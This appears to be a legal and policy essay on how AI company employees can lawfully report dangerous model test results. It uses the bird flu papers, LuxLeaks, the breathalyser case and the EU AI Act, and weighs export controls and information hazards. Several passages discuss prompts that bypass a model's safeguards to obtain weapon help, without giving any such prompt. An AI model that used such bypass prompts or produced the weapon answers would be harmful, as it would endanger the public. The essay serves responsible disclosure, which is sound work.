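| Answers about chemical, biological or missile technology | Possibly, if they contain unpublished information needed for a controlled item | Whether a model's answer repeats public sources |
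| Model weights | Probably technology, but no longer on the control list by name | Whether the recipient or use requires a licence |
| Detailed answers about nuclear weapons | Possibly Restricted Data | Only the government may be able to tell |

The model's answers are the hardest part to judge. Harvard Law Review discusses law professor Alan Rozenshtein's suggestion that an individual output could count as technology if it contains information necessary to develop a controlled item. This is more convincing than treating access to the whole model as an export, because the user actually receives the answer. The exclusion for published information should apply if the model has only paraphrased a textbook, but the employee may not be able to rely on it if the model has combined scattered sources into something new, as Morland did.

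A foreign colleague in the same office can probably receive the finding and the scores without a licence. For controlled answers, his citizenship and immigration status matter. The rules treat a French citizen on a work visa as a foreign person, but not one with a green card. Many kinds of technology can go to citizens of allied countries without a licence, and the company may already have a licence that covers him. If he works in a London office, sending him the report is an ordinary export whatever his nationality, unless an exclusion applies.

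The same rules apply to a foreign national at an outside evaluator such as METR, even if the developer has told its staff to share information with the evaluator. The employee could give the controlled answers to an American at METR and the general findings to his foreign colleague. That would be awkward for a small team, but the colleague could still understand how serious the result was.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had helped examine Fable 5's safeguards before the release. The letter of 12 June would have required Anthropic to get a licence before letting the institute use either model again. But the letter restricted the models, and nothing in its published wording suggests that it prohibited an employee from telling the institute what an earlier test had found. The regulations also contain an exception for some exports of controlled technology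 to agencies of cooperating governments, which may cover the institute. Export rules are therefore a smaller obstacle to such disclosures than trade secret law, whose federal immunity does not cover disclosures to foreign officials.

That exception may not cover the EU AI Office, because the office belongs to the European Commission, not to a national government. The employee could still describe the danger and say which records the company holds, so that the office can request them. She should not send either body detailed nuclear answers. The Atomic Energy Act allows the US government to share some Restricted Data with allies under formal agreements, but an employee cannot make such an agreement.

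### Whether the rules make an exception for whistleblowers

The Atomic Energy Act and both sets of export regulations lack a general exception for whistleblowers. The federal trade secret immunity and SB 53 do not provide one, and the pending AI Whistleblower Protection Act probably would not either, because it covers only lawful acts.

Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act protects employees of nuclear power companies and certain Energy Department contractors from retaliation for reporting violations of nuclear safety law. Most AI developers fall into neither group. Even at a covered employer, this protection would not authorise an employee to give Restricted Data to an uncleared person.

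The nearest thing to an exception for safety reports concerns computer security. Commerce controls some technology for "intrusion software", which can defeat a computer's defences, but its entry for that technology excludes "vulnerability disclosure". A researcher may therefore tell the people responsible for fixing a flaw how it works, even if they are abroad. If an AI model finds a serious flaw in a program that volunteers in Germany maintain, an employee could probably send them the details. The exclusion would not cover sending them a model's answers about making a nerve agent.

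BIS could write a similar exclusion for AI safety, covering only reports sent to listed evaluators and allied government institutes to help them assess or reduce a danger. Defenders of the present rules could object that an employee may misjudge what is dangerous, and that a foreign evaluator may not store the report securely. Requiring secure delivery and keeping export controls on weights and detailed weapon instructions would address most of that objection.

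Until then, an employee can avoid most export problems by reporting within the United States. Giving an unclassified document to an American official there is not an export, so she needs no licence or exception. Restricted Data remains a problem because the official also needs authority to receive it. Reporting domestically also doesn't help if the only experts who understand the danger are foreign.

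It is less clear whether an employee needs a licence to publish. The Commerce Department's rules stop covering unclassified technology once it is freely available, and the text of the exclusion does not say that the owner must have agreed. An employee might therefore argue that posting a report online needs no licence, even though emailing the same report to one foreigner would. A court might not accept that a leak becomes lawful by making the technology public, and the State Department has claimed that people need its approval before they put military technical data into the public domain.

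## Dangerous knowledge: the bird flu papers and reports of hazardous AI capabilities

An employee can report through a lawful channel and still do harm by revealing too much, such as instructions for a weapon in a test report. Biologists and governments faced a similar problem in 2011 and 2012, when they argued over two bird flu papers and looked for a way to give the dangerous details only to people who needed them.

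### Idea, data and attention hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. He called specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, a "data hazard". A general idea can also be hazardous, because a capable reader may work out the details, sometimes from proof alone that the thing is possible. An "attention hazard" arises when someone points to information that is already public. A person who wants to cause harm has many methods to consider, and may learn from a warning which ones are worth pursuing.

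The test report on help with weapons could create more than one of these hazards. The model's answers are a data hazard if they contain working instructions. The finding that the model gives such help is mostly an attention hazard. People have long discussed whether chatbots could do this, but readers would learn from a headline naming the model which one to try. People outside the company can do little with that knowledge until they can use the model, so a warning before release is less hazardous than one made afterwards.

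Bostrom also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may conclude that the idea is valuable. The government's suit against *The Progressive* had this effect.

### The bird flu papers

The H5N1 bird flu virus rarely infected people but killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. It did not spread easily from person to person, and scientists wanted to know whether it could evolve to do so. Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin-Madison each altered the virus so it could pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and submitted a paper to *Science*, while Kawaoka submitted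 his to *Nature*.

According to Susan Ehrlich's *H5N1* (2014), White House security staff saw the manuscripts and passed their concerns to the health department. Ehrlich, a retired judge, sat on the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), the expert committee that the department asked for advice. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. In a statement reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the board's members called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences.

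The board could only advise, but according to CTV News, the journals and authors reluctantly agreed to withhold the details, provided that the government set up a system for sharing them with health authorities and flu researchers who needed them. In January 2012 leading flu researchers paused this kind of experiment for 60 days, and later extended the pause into 2013.

The World Health Organization (WHO), by contrast, warned that the H5N1 work must not undermine a 2011 agreement under which countries where dangerous flu viruses circulate share samples, and the countries that receive them share the benefits of the research. A country that sent samples and then could not read the results might reasonably ask why it should send more. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* (Murdock and Koepsell, 2014) recounts that a WHO meeting in Geneva that February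 agreed by consensus that the journals should publish both papers without restrictions.

The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. It unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the revised papers would not help anyone misuse the research in the near term. They also thought that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous viruses in the wild, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation. The minority thought Fouchier's paper would directly help someone make a dangerous virus. They also doubted the benefits, because the virus might evolve differently in nature and existing surveillance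 was too slow to catch it before it spread.

All 18 voters had read the same manuscript, heard from the authors and received a classified briefing, yet they disagreed about how dangerous the altered virus was. An employee judging what her own report might enable usually has no such advice, and she could easily get it wrong.

Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, complained in a leaked letter that the March meeting was "one-sided". He wrote that the board had heard how useful the papers would be for surveillance but had received no briefing on how well surveillance worked. That was a serious omission, since the papers' expected benefit depended on it.

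### The failed search for a way to share the details

The board changed its mind for practical as well as scientific reasons. A member told CTV News after the March meeting that the board would have preferred to keep the details out of the papers but had concluded that this was not feasible. A later summary by the NSABB (2016) refers to "legal and logistical barriers to redaction".

Export law was one barrier. American export rules generally exclude published information, but they apply when part of a paper is withheld for security reasons. CTV News reported that the rules would have made it impossible to share the withheld data. Publishing the details was therefore legally easier than sending them to a few foreign laboratories that needed them.

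*Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* explains that no single body was able and willing to decide who should receive the full papers, because Fouchier's laboratory was in the Netherlands and one of the journals was international. The board's majority and minority both called for a secure way to share sensitive research, but none existed when they had to vote.

The Dutch government also intervened, and saw an export licence as its only available means of doing so, according to a presentation published by UNODA (2021), the United Nations' disarmament office. Fouchier at first planned to publish without one. In CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*, a ministry spokeswoman warned that he could face up to six years in prison and $102,000 in fines. He applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in April 2012. *Science* published his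 paper in June, according to The Scientist's *H5N1 Researcher Continues Legal Battle*, and *Nature* published Kawaoka's.

Fouchier argued his work was fundamental research, which European export rules exempt. Koos van der Bruggen, who had helped develop a Dutch biosecurity code of conduct, found this inconsistent, because at other times Fouchier had said the work was meant to help prevent bird flu or find vaccines. Van der Bruggen made this point in an interview in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015).

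Erasmus challenged the licence requirement in court and lost in September 2013. An appeals court annulled that ruling in the summer of 2015, holding that the lower court should never have heard the case because Erasmus had already received its licence. Van der Bruggen thought that scientists would still have to apply for licences, and that anyone who wanted to challenge the requirement would have to sue before applying, which could delay a paper for years.

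The dispute over the bird flu papers lasted from autumn to the following summer. An AI company may release a model within weeks of testing it, so an employee cannot wait that long for governments to decide who may read her report. Officials would need to choose the recipients, obtain any export licences and set up secure storage before the first warning arrived.

### Four levels of detail in a safety report

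Removing details from an AI safety report would probably hinder fewer people than removing them from the bird flu papers. Many laboratories around the world might have used the list of mutations to monitor the virus, while few people need a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, apart from those repairing the safeguards or checking the repair.

An employee can decide what to remove by asking how much each part of the report would let a reader do.

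| Level of detail | What the employee would reveal | Hazard if she published it | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | The model helps people build weapons once someone bypasses its safeguards | Draws attention to the model, mainly if people can already use it | Anyone deciding whether to investigate |
| Severity | How much the model helps, with what kind of weapon, and how skilled the user must be | May point an attacker to the most promising kind of weapon | Officials deciding how urgent the case is |
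| Measurement | How many testers took part, what kinds of tasks they set and who judged the answers | Low for a general account, higher if it includes the test questions | Experts checking whether the finding is sound |
| Reproduction | The working prompts and the model's full answers | May give readers what they need to cause harm | People repairing the safeguards or repeating the test securely |

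To open an inquiry, ask the company for its records or urge it to postpone the release, an official usually needs to know only that the danger exists and how severe it is. If the company objects, he also needs to know how the testers measured the danger. The company might say that the questions were unrealistic, or that a person with a search engine would have done just as well. The official could answer the second objection if he knew that the testers had compared the model's users with people who had only a search engine.

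The official rarely needs the employee to give him the means to reproduce the result. If he has the power to demand records, she can tell him which file contains the prompts, and a secure laboratory can repeat the test. She has a stronger reason to preserve the prompts herself if she fears the company will delete them. Even then, her lawyer could keep them in secure storage while the official reads the rest of her report.

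Developers and evaluators already withhold different amounts of detail. In 2026 Anthropic publicly disputed the seriousness of the vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers had found with Fable 5, and readers could follow the dispute without seeing a working prompt. Anthropic discloses much less about nuclear tests. Its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 left out even the government's high-level results, so readers learned that somebody had checked for a danger but not how severe it was. Nuclear secrecy may justify this, but it leaves the public dependent on the government and the company to judge the danger.

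OpenAI redacted material from the findings that METR could share after its 2026 pilot. Readers who know only that something was removed cannot tell whether it was a dangerous prompt or an embarrassing score. The company could label each redaction with the level of detail it removed, without revealing the content. Readers would then have more reason to question a redaction labelled "severity" than one labelled "reproduction".

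The levels sometimes overlap. A precise description of severity can reveal which part of a weapon project the model helps with most, and a test question can contain a useful idea. The employee could tell an official which kind of weapon is involved and tell the public only that the model helps with weapons capable of mass casualties. The bird flu board had a similar problem, because publishing the conclusions, as it planned, would still reveal that the experiment could work. Fouchier had already announced that in Malta, so the board could protect only the details.

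### Staged disclosure of software flaws

Computer security researchers have a routine for releasing dangerous details gradually. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, gives the maker time to repair it and then publishes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. Without a deadline, a maker could delay publication forever and would have less reason to hurry. In 2025 the team also began announcing flaws within about a week of reporting them, naming the maker and product but giving no technical details.

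A prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards resembles a software flaw, because the developer can retrain the model or add a filter, and the prompt may then stop working. But if the model has written instructions for a weapon, those remain dangerous even after the developer fixes the model. Once a disclosure deadline passes, it could be reasonable to publish the existence and severity of the danger, and perhaps the prompt if it no longer works on any public model, but the weapon instructions should never be published.

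The routine also assumes that the maker does not know about the flaw. The employee's managers have already read her report and decided to release the model, so telling them again achieves little. An official could set the deadline instead, giving the company a few weeks to repair the safeguards or answer the finding, and publishing a general warning if it did neither. If the release was only days away, the deadline would have to be much shorter.

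Other developers may need to know too, because a prompt that works on one company's model sometimes works on a rival's. Bommasani and colleagues would first tell the people who can fix a vulnerability, and in such cases those people include rivals. The company that found the prompt might prefer to let competitors discover the problem themselves. A government testing institute could pass on the warning without saying which company or employee supplied it.

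Staged disclosure works badly for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot fix copies people already have. A public warning may also encourage people to keep the vulnerable version. Officials could still warn those who guard against the weapon itself, and tell them what to watch for. These include companies that screen orders for dangerous materials.

### Whether protecting disclosures spreads dangerous knowledge

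The Institute for Law & AI warns that an overly broad whistleblower law could spread dangerous capabilities. That risk is a good reason not to protect an employee who posts working prompts and full answers online. The instructions would be just as dangerous if she meant well, and punishing her later would not undo their release.

The objection is much weaker against a confidential report to an official. The official has no use for the weapon instructions, and people inside the company already have access to the same file. One more reader adds some risk of theft or carelessness, but much less than publication would. A law limited to confidential reports would also not protect anyone who spread the instructions.

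Companies could make a better argument that collecting many reports in one place is dangerous. If every developer's employees sent their worst findings to the same office, a spy could break into that office instead of having to steal from several companies. The office could reduce this danger by recording only that each problem exists, how severe it is and how it was measured, and leaving the prompts with the developer under an order to preserve them. It would need its own copy of the prompts only if it had reason to distrust the developer.

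Public disclosures are harder to judge when they leave out how to reproduce the dangerous capability. Naming a released model can still draw attention to it, but the warning also reaches customers, legislators and other developers, who may be able to reduce the danger. The case for protecting the employee is strongest when the company has refused to act and her warning gives attackers little they couldn't guess. It is weaker if the company is already fixing the model and needs only a few more days.

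### Danger as an excuse for commercial secrecy

A company can also call information hazardous because publishing it would cost the company money. Bostrom's list of information hazards is broad enough to include an "intellectual property hazard", the risk that a competitor will obtain a firm's secrets, and an "embarrassment hazard". Both are risks to the company and need not involve harm to anyone else. When a company says that disclosure would be hazardous, an official should ask who would be harmed.

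How dangerous information is often doesn't match its commercial value. A prompt that gets past a model's safeguards could be very dangerous to the public but of little use to a rival. A rival could benefit greatly from a sentence revealing that a new model does more of its reasoning out of sight, though the sentence would not help anyone build a weapon. The company may have a good case for protecting that sentence as a trade secret. It should make that case openly rather than call the sentence dangerous, because the law has different exceptions for trade secrets and officials can weigh a commercial loss differently from a threat to life.

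Outsiders cannot easily check a claim that information is dangerous, since they would have to see the information first. SB 53 does not require anyone to check developers' redactions before publication. Government specialists could check the answers about weapons, as the National Nuclear Security Administration already does for Anthropic's nuclear tests. An outside evaluator with access to the original report may be better at spotting claims of danger made for commercial reasons, though its staff may lack the clearance to read the most sensitive parts. If the dispute reached court, a judge could read the pages in private with an expert's help.

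The reviewer would also need to be independent. Ehrlich proposed replacing the NSABB with a presidential commission that had its own staff and budget, access to security information and the power to call its own meetings and set its own agenda. The agency that had funded the research would have only a limited part in the discussion, because it had an interest in publication. Such powers would have partly addressed Osterholm's complaint about the March meeting. In a review of AI redactions, the developer would usually have the opposite interest, since it profits from keeping a bad result secret. The developer should be able to explain its reasons to the reviewers but not choose what else they read.

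Such a commission would still have to explain its decisions. Ehrlich recalls that the NSABB's secrecy led to inaccurate leaks and to criticism from people who had not read the manuscripts, and that members could not reply without breaking confidentiality. Reviewers of AI reports could avoid some of this by publishing a short statement of what kind of detail they withheld and whose safety it threatened.

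### Letting only general descriptions leave the company

One way to protect both kinds of secret is to let employees report a problem outside the company only in general terms. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes a version of this among six ways for countries to check whether others are keeping an AI agreement. Its whistleblower programmes would cover "narrowly scoped, non-public" reports by staff. An engineer could report, for example, that her company had trained a model in an undeclared data centre, without describing the model's design.

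Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, especially compared with monitoring devices that do not yet exist. They are less sure how well the programmes would work. That depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to those responsible, so a project with a small, committed staff might never produce a whistleblower.

A general description is enough for the AI Whistleblower Initiative's Third Opinion service, because an employee who uses the service only wants to know whether her worry is reasonable. A description is less useful for persuading an official to stop a release, because the company can deny it. An official who receives only a description therefore needs the power to inspect the company's records, or someone he trusts must be able to repeat the test on the company's premises.

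Companies and employees may also disagree about what counts as general. Leopold Aschenbrenner says he and OpenAI did so over a single line in his planning document. Legislators could prevent many such disputes by listing what an employee may always tell an authorised official: that a danger exists, how severe it is, in general terms how testers measured it, and where the company keeps the evidence. The company could then ask for special handling of the prompts, answers and designs, but could not punish the employee for sending the description.

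## European and British exceptions: LuxLeaks and the breathalyser case

European and British judges have sometimes protected people who revealed secrets about lawful conduct. The US trade secret immunity does not protect them, because it requires a suspected violation of law. European judges weigh the public's interest in the information against the harm of revealing it. That can help an employee who knows of dangerous but lawful conduct, but she may wait years to learn how the judges will rule.

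### The tax returns from PwC

Raphaël Halet worked in Luxembourg for the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), which negotiated favourable tax agreements for multinational companies. In 2010 an auditor at the firm copied 45,000 pages of documents the day before he left and later gave them to a journalist. After a television programme used some of them, Halet offered the journalist more. In late 2012 he handed over 16 documents: 14 tax returns and two covering letters. An association of journalists published them online in November 2014 under the name "Luxleaks".

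PwC identified Halet and dismissed him. He agreed to pay it a symbolic one euro and to let it register a €10 million mortgage against his property. A criminal court gave him a nine-month suspended prison sentence and a €1,000 fine for offences that included theft and breach of professional secrecy. The appeal judges removed the prison sentence but kept the fine. They accepted that the auditor was a whistleblower when he gave his documents to the journalist, but thought the tax returns Halet disclosed added nothing essential to a debate that had already begun.

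Halet complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which hears cases against 46 countries, including the United Kingdom and every member of the European Union. He relied on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. A panel of seven judges ruled against him by five votes to two in 2021. The ruling alarmed experts on whistleblowing and press freedom, according to *Halet v Luxembourg* (Voorhoof, 2023). The court's Grand Chamber of 17 judges reheard the case and found by 12 votes to five that Luxembourg had violated Article 10. It awarded him €15,000 in damages and €40,000 for his costs.

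In the European Court of Human Rights' *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the majority applied six criteria from an earlier case, *Guja v. Moldova* (2008):

- whether the person had another way to raise the alarm;
- the public interest in the information;
- whether the information was authentic;
- the harm to the employer;
- whether the person acted in good faith;
- the severity of the punishment.

Nobody disputed that Halet's documents were genuine or that he had acted in good faith. The judges disagreed mainly about how to weigh the public interest against the harm from disclosure. The majority thought that well-known companies' tax returns helped ordinary people understand a technical subject, and that a public debate could need more than one disclosure. PwC's reputation had suffered some damage, but after a difficult year its turnover and workforce had grown.

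The majority also held that courts must now consider all the harm a disclosure causes, including harm to the employer's clients and to the public. In Halet's case, that included harm to the public interest in preventing theft and preserving professional secrecy. The majority still found that the public interest in the tax returns outweighed the harm, and that even a small fine could deter others from speaking out.

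The first part of this reasoning would help an employee who disclosed a test report on a model's ability to assist with weapons, since few subjects concern the public more. The wider view of harm would count against her if she published the prompts that worked. She would also have to check her facts as far as she could. In *Gawlik v. Liechtenstein* (2021), the same court accepted the dismissal of a doctor who had reported suspected killings of patients without consulting the paper files, which would have shown that his suspicion was unfounded.

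### Why the court protected a disclosure about lawful conduct

The tax agreements were legal in Luxembourg, and obtaining them was PwC's normal business. The Strasbourg court normally expects employees to report to a superior or another competent body first. It did not expect this of Halet, because his managers had no wrongdoing to stop. The majority held that when an employer's ordinary, lawful activity is the problem, an employee may report it directly to someone outside the organisation and, where necessary, to the media.

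The European Court of Human Rights ranked the kinds of information an employee might reveal by public interest. Information about illegal conduct ranks highest, followed by information about conduct that is legal but "reprehensible", and then information that merely sparks a debate about whether the public has suffered harm. The majority cited an earlier case about staff shortages in a German home for the elderly as an example of a shortcoming that may be very important to the public even if it is lawful.

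Four of the five dissenters wrote a joint opinion criticising the third category as too vague. They argued that almost anything can spark a debate, including a politician's health or bank balance, and that a doctor or bank clerk should not be free to reveal either. They have a point, since neither an employee nor her employer can easily predict whether judges will find a debate important enough. But the dissenters accepted that PwC's tax practices belonged in the second category, so they were not objecting that the practices were lawful.

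Releasing a model that gives serious help with a weapon would fit the second category better than the third, at least if managers knew about the result and chose to ignore it. A disagreement over how quickly a company should develop AI would probably belong in the third, where the employee would need a stronger reason to reveal anything confidential.

The Convention binds governments, so an employee cannot use it to sue her company directly. It still affects private disputes because national courts must respect it when they decide whether to punish her, uphold her dismissal or order her to pay damages.

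### The exceptions in the Trade Secrets Directive

The European Union adopted its Trade Secrets Directive in 2016 to give owners of secrets similar remedies in every member state. A directive sets out what national laws must achieve, and each country then writes its own statute. Article 5, reproduced in *Acquisition, use and disclosure of trade secrets* on the British government's legislation website, lists cases in which courts must dismiss an owner's claim.

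One exception covers people exercising freedom of expression and information, including the media. Another covers people who acquire, use or disclose a secret "for revealing misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity", if they acted to protect the general public interest. The exception lists illegal activity separately, so misconduct ought to include some legal conduct. Article 5 also lets workers disclose a secret to their representatives, such as a union or works council, when the representatives need it to do their job.

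*Trade secrets* (2016), by the German business groups BDI and BDA, called the draft directive's protection of informants "unduly strong". "Misconduct" is a vague word, and an employee might apply it to any business practice she disliked. The European Parliament's summary describes a narrower exception, for disclosures that reveal "directly relevant" misconduct and serve the public interest. On that reading, an employee could reveal a bad test result but not the unrelated design of the next model.

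Countries have also worded the exception differently. Under the directive, it depends on what the person meant to achieve, whereas under Germany's statute it depends on whether the disclosure was suitable for protecting the general public interest. An employee who was angry about a missed promotion should therefore find it easier to rely on the exception in Germany than in a country that copied the directive's wording.

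Like the American immunity, Article 5 leaves large gaps. It blocks the remedies that the directive gives to owners of trade secrets, but it does not protect the employee from dismissal or prosecution. Luxembourg convicted Halet of offences such as theft and breach of professional secrecy, so a trade secret exception alone would not have protected him.

### What the Whistleblower Directive adds

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), closes most of these gaps for people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas, including product safety, public health and consumer protection. A breach can be an unlawful act or one that defeats the purpose of the rules. The employee needs reasonable grounds to believe her information is true, and she may report a breach that has not yet happened but is very likely to happen.

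Under Article 21, an employee who reports in accordance with the directive breaks no restriction on disclosure and incurs no liability "of any kind" for the report. The immunity covers claims for breach of contract, copyright infringement and disclosure of trade secrets. The article also treats her disclosure of a trade secret as lawful under the Trade Secrets Directive. These protections apply only if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach.

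The word "necessary" limits how much she may safely send. To show that a company has ignored a dangerous test result, she probably needs to disclose the result, and perhaps the pages on how the testers measured it. Sending the company's whole code repository would be hard to justify. Whether she needs to include the working prompts depends on whether the authority could obtain them from the company.

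Article 21 also protects a whistleblower from liability for acquiring the information, unless acquiring it was a crime in itself. An employee who copies a report she can open at work should therefore be safe from the kind of property claim that Unum brought against Timothy Loftus. If she breaks into a colleague's account, national criminal law still applies.

If the company dismisses the whistleblower, it must prove that it had a justified reason unconnected with her report. She only needs to show that she made the report and then suffered harm. The company cannot use an employment contract or an arbitration clause to remove these rights. Member states must penalise anyone who brings vexatious lawsuits against whistleblowers or knowingly reports false information.

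Article 15 lets her go public if she has reported to an authority, whether or not she told the company first, and nobody has taken appropriate action in time. Authorities normally have three months to respond, or six in justified cases. She may go public at once if she reasonably believes that the breach could be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, for example because the damage would be irreversible. The same applies if reporting to the authority would expose her to retaliation or probably achieve nothing, perhaps because someone might destroy the evidence.

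A plan to release a dangerous model next week could satisfy the rule on imminent danger, especially if anyone will be able to download the weights. The rule would be harder to satisfy if the release were months away and the authority had just begun to investigate. Even in an emergency, an employee may publish only what she reasonably thinks is necessary.

The directive protects internal reports, reports to authorities and public disclosures, but not an employee's private conversation with an outside evaluator such as METR. In an emergency, she might therefore be safer publishing a warning than asking an expert about it in confidence. A company could solve this by appointing an outside organisation to run its internal reporting channel, which the directive allows. Researchers at an evaluator are better protected when they report a breach themselves, because the directive covers breaches at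 another organisation they had contact with through work.

This protection does not cover classified information, because Article 21 is subject to Article 3, which leaves national and EU secrecy laws in force. Article 3 also preserves legal professional privilege, so a company lawyer who learns of the test report while giving advice may be unable to report it. The European Convention has no such fixed exclusion. In *Bucur and Toma v. Romania* (2013), the Strasbourg court found that Romania had violated the Convention by convicting an intelligence officer who had revealed what he believed was illegal telephone tapping.

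### Reports about the AI Act since August 2026

Before 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive did not specifically cover reports of AI Act breaches. To be protected, an employee had to argue that the same conduct also broke a rule in an area the directive already covered, such as product safety. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* quotes the European Commission's warning that protection against retaliation would extend to AI Act reports only from that date.

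Article 87 of the Act made that change. Its single sentence, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the directive to reports of infringements and to the people who make them. In July 2026 the European Union amended much of the Act and postponed the main rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendments did not change Article 87 or its effective date. Employees can therefore use the new protection now, but they cannot yet report breaches of the postponed rules.

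The rules on the most capable models have not been postponed, and the AI Office began enforcing them on 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Companies whose models may pose systemic risks must address risks of large-scale harm, including from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. A company may well breach that duty if it releases a model that gives serious help with such a weapon and testers can easily bypass the model's safeguards. The employee in Europe can therefore find a law the company may have broken more easily than her American colleague can.

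She can use the AI Office's online whistleblower tool. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* says that the office confirms receipt within seven working days and tells the whistleblower within 14 whether it can handle the case. It aims to report back within three months, or six in exceptional cases, on what it has done. The tool encrypts reports and lets the office ask her questions while she remains anonymous. The directive protects people who report to EU bodies on the same terms as those who report to a national authority.

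The directive is addressed to governments, so an employee whose company dismisses her will normally sue under her own country's whistleblower statute. If that statute lists the EU laws it covers and the AI Act is not among them, the company might argue that the statute does not cover her, and a court would have to decide how far Article 87 protects her anyway. An employee in California is in a weaker position, because although the AI Office may welcome her report, an Irish or French labour court is unlikely to be able to make a San Francisco company reinstate her.

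### What Article 78 requires of officials

Article 78 of the AI Act, which the July amendments left unchanged, requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. They must protect trade secrets, including source code, as well as investigations, national security interests and classified information. DATUREX's *Recital 167* reproduces the Act's explanation that this duty is meant to help EU and national authorities trust each other and work together.

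Authorities may request only the data strictly necessary to assess risks and use their powers. They must protect it with adequate cybersecurity measures and delete it when they no longer need it. These rules are more specific than SB 53's, which impose no storage duty for employee reports. But the limit on requests does not cover what an employee sends unasked. If she uploads far more than the authority needs, it can only secure the material and delete what it does not use.

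Article 78 protects trade secrets, except in the cases listed in Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive. An official who revealed misconduct in the public interest could try to rely on this exception. Article 78 also allows authorities to warn one another and to share information with regulators outside the EU under confidentiality agreements.

The duty extends to outside experts who help apply the Act. If the AI Office hired an evaluator to test the model, the office could pass on the employee's report, and the evaluator would have to keep its contents confidential. The report would then reach someone who understands it without leaving the employee exposed, although she can't control whether the office hires anyone.

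The July amendments added safeguards for the AI systems that the AI Office now supervises directly, such as a chatbot from the company that developed its underlying model. The office may use information from those investigations only for the purposes of the Act. A company facing a penalty can see the office's file, subject to protection of other people's business secrets, and the office can disclose what it needs to prove an infringement. An employee whose report becomes the main evidence may therefore struggle to stay anonymous, because managers could recognise details that only a few people knew.

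### The breathalyser papers

English judges developed a public interest defence to breach of confidence claims long before the EU directives. In the nineteenth century they described it as a rule that nobody can be bound to keep "iniquity" secret. In *Lion Laboratories v. Evans* (1984), the Court of Appeal extended the defence to secrets that revealed no wrongdoing.

Lion Laboratories made the Intoximeter 3000, one of two devices the Home Office had approved for measuring alcohol in drivers' breath. Courts relied on its readings to convict people of drink-driving. Two technicians left the company with copies of internal papers that cast doubt on the device's accuracy, and gave them to the *Daily Express*. The company sued for breach of confidence and copyright infringement and obtained an order against publication.

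The Court of Appeal lifted the order so that the newspaper could publish. Lion Laboratories had not necessarily done anything wrong, but the judges saw no good reason to limit the defence to cases of misconduct. If the device was unreliable, innocent people might lose their licences or go to prison. The judges found the evidence serious enough for the public to see before a trial, but did not decide whether the device was unreliable.

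Lord Justice Stephenson cautioned that what interests the public is not always in the public interest, and that newspapers have a commercial reason to confuse the two. He added that an informant may serve the public better by going to the police or another responsible body than to the press. In this case the obvious body was the Home Office, which had approved the device and might have been reluctant to admit a mistake.

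Like the Intoximeter papers, an AI test report contains a company's own evidence that its product may be unsafe, and outsiders who have to trust the product cannot easily test it themselves. But printing doubts about a breath-testing device did not help anyone commit a crime. Printing the prompts used to test an AI model might, so a judge would probably be more willing to let a newspaper print the finding than the prompts that produced it.

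Later judges have weighed the public interest in disclosure more closely against the duty of confidence. In 2006 the Court of Appeal ruled against a newspaper that had printed extracts from the Prince of Wales's private travel journal, which a former employee had leaked. The judges said that a court should ask whether breaking the duty of confidence was in the public interest, and that it is not enough for the subject to be of public interest. *Lion Laboratories* would probably be decided the same way under that test, because the danger to innocent drivers was a reason to break the confidence.

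The United Kingdom, then still in the EU, implemented the Trade Secrets Directive through the Trade Secrets (Enforcement, etc.) Regulations 2018, which contain no version of Article 5's list of exceptions. Under the regulations, disclosing a trade secret is unlawful when it is a breach of confidence, which leaves the public interest defence to judges. The factors a judge considers when deciding on an injunction under the regulations include the public interest and fundamental rights. This keeps the law flexible, but an employee who wants to know whether she is protected has to read court decisions, such as the breathalyser case, instead of a short list.

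### Confidentiality clauses and the Public Interest Disclosure Act

The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects British workers from dismissal and other punishment for whistleblowing, through a part it added to the Employment Rights Act 1996. A worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of problem. These include a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, and a danger to somebody's health or safety, even if the danger involves no breach of the law.

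The danger has to exist already or be "likely". In *Kraus v. Penna* (2004), a case about breaches of legal obligations, an employment appeal judge took "likely" to mean more probable than not. If a tribunal applied that test to AI, a tester who thought a model had a 5% chance of contributing to a massacre might struggle to meet it. She could reply that this risk already endangers people, much as an unsafe bridge does before it falls. That seems the better reading, but the drafters did not have rare catastrophes in mind.

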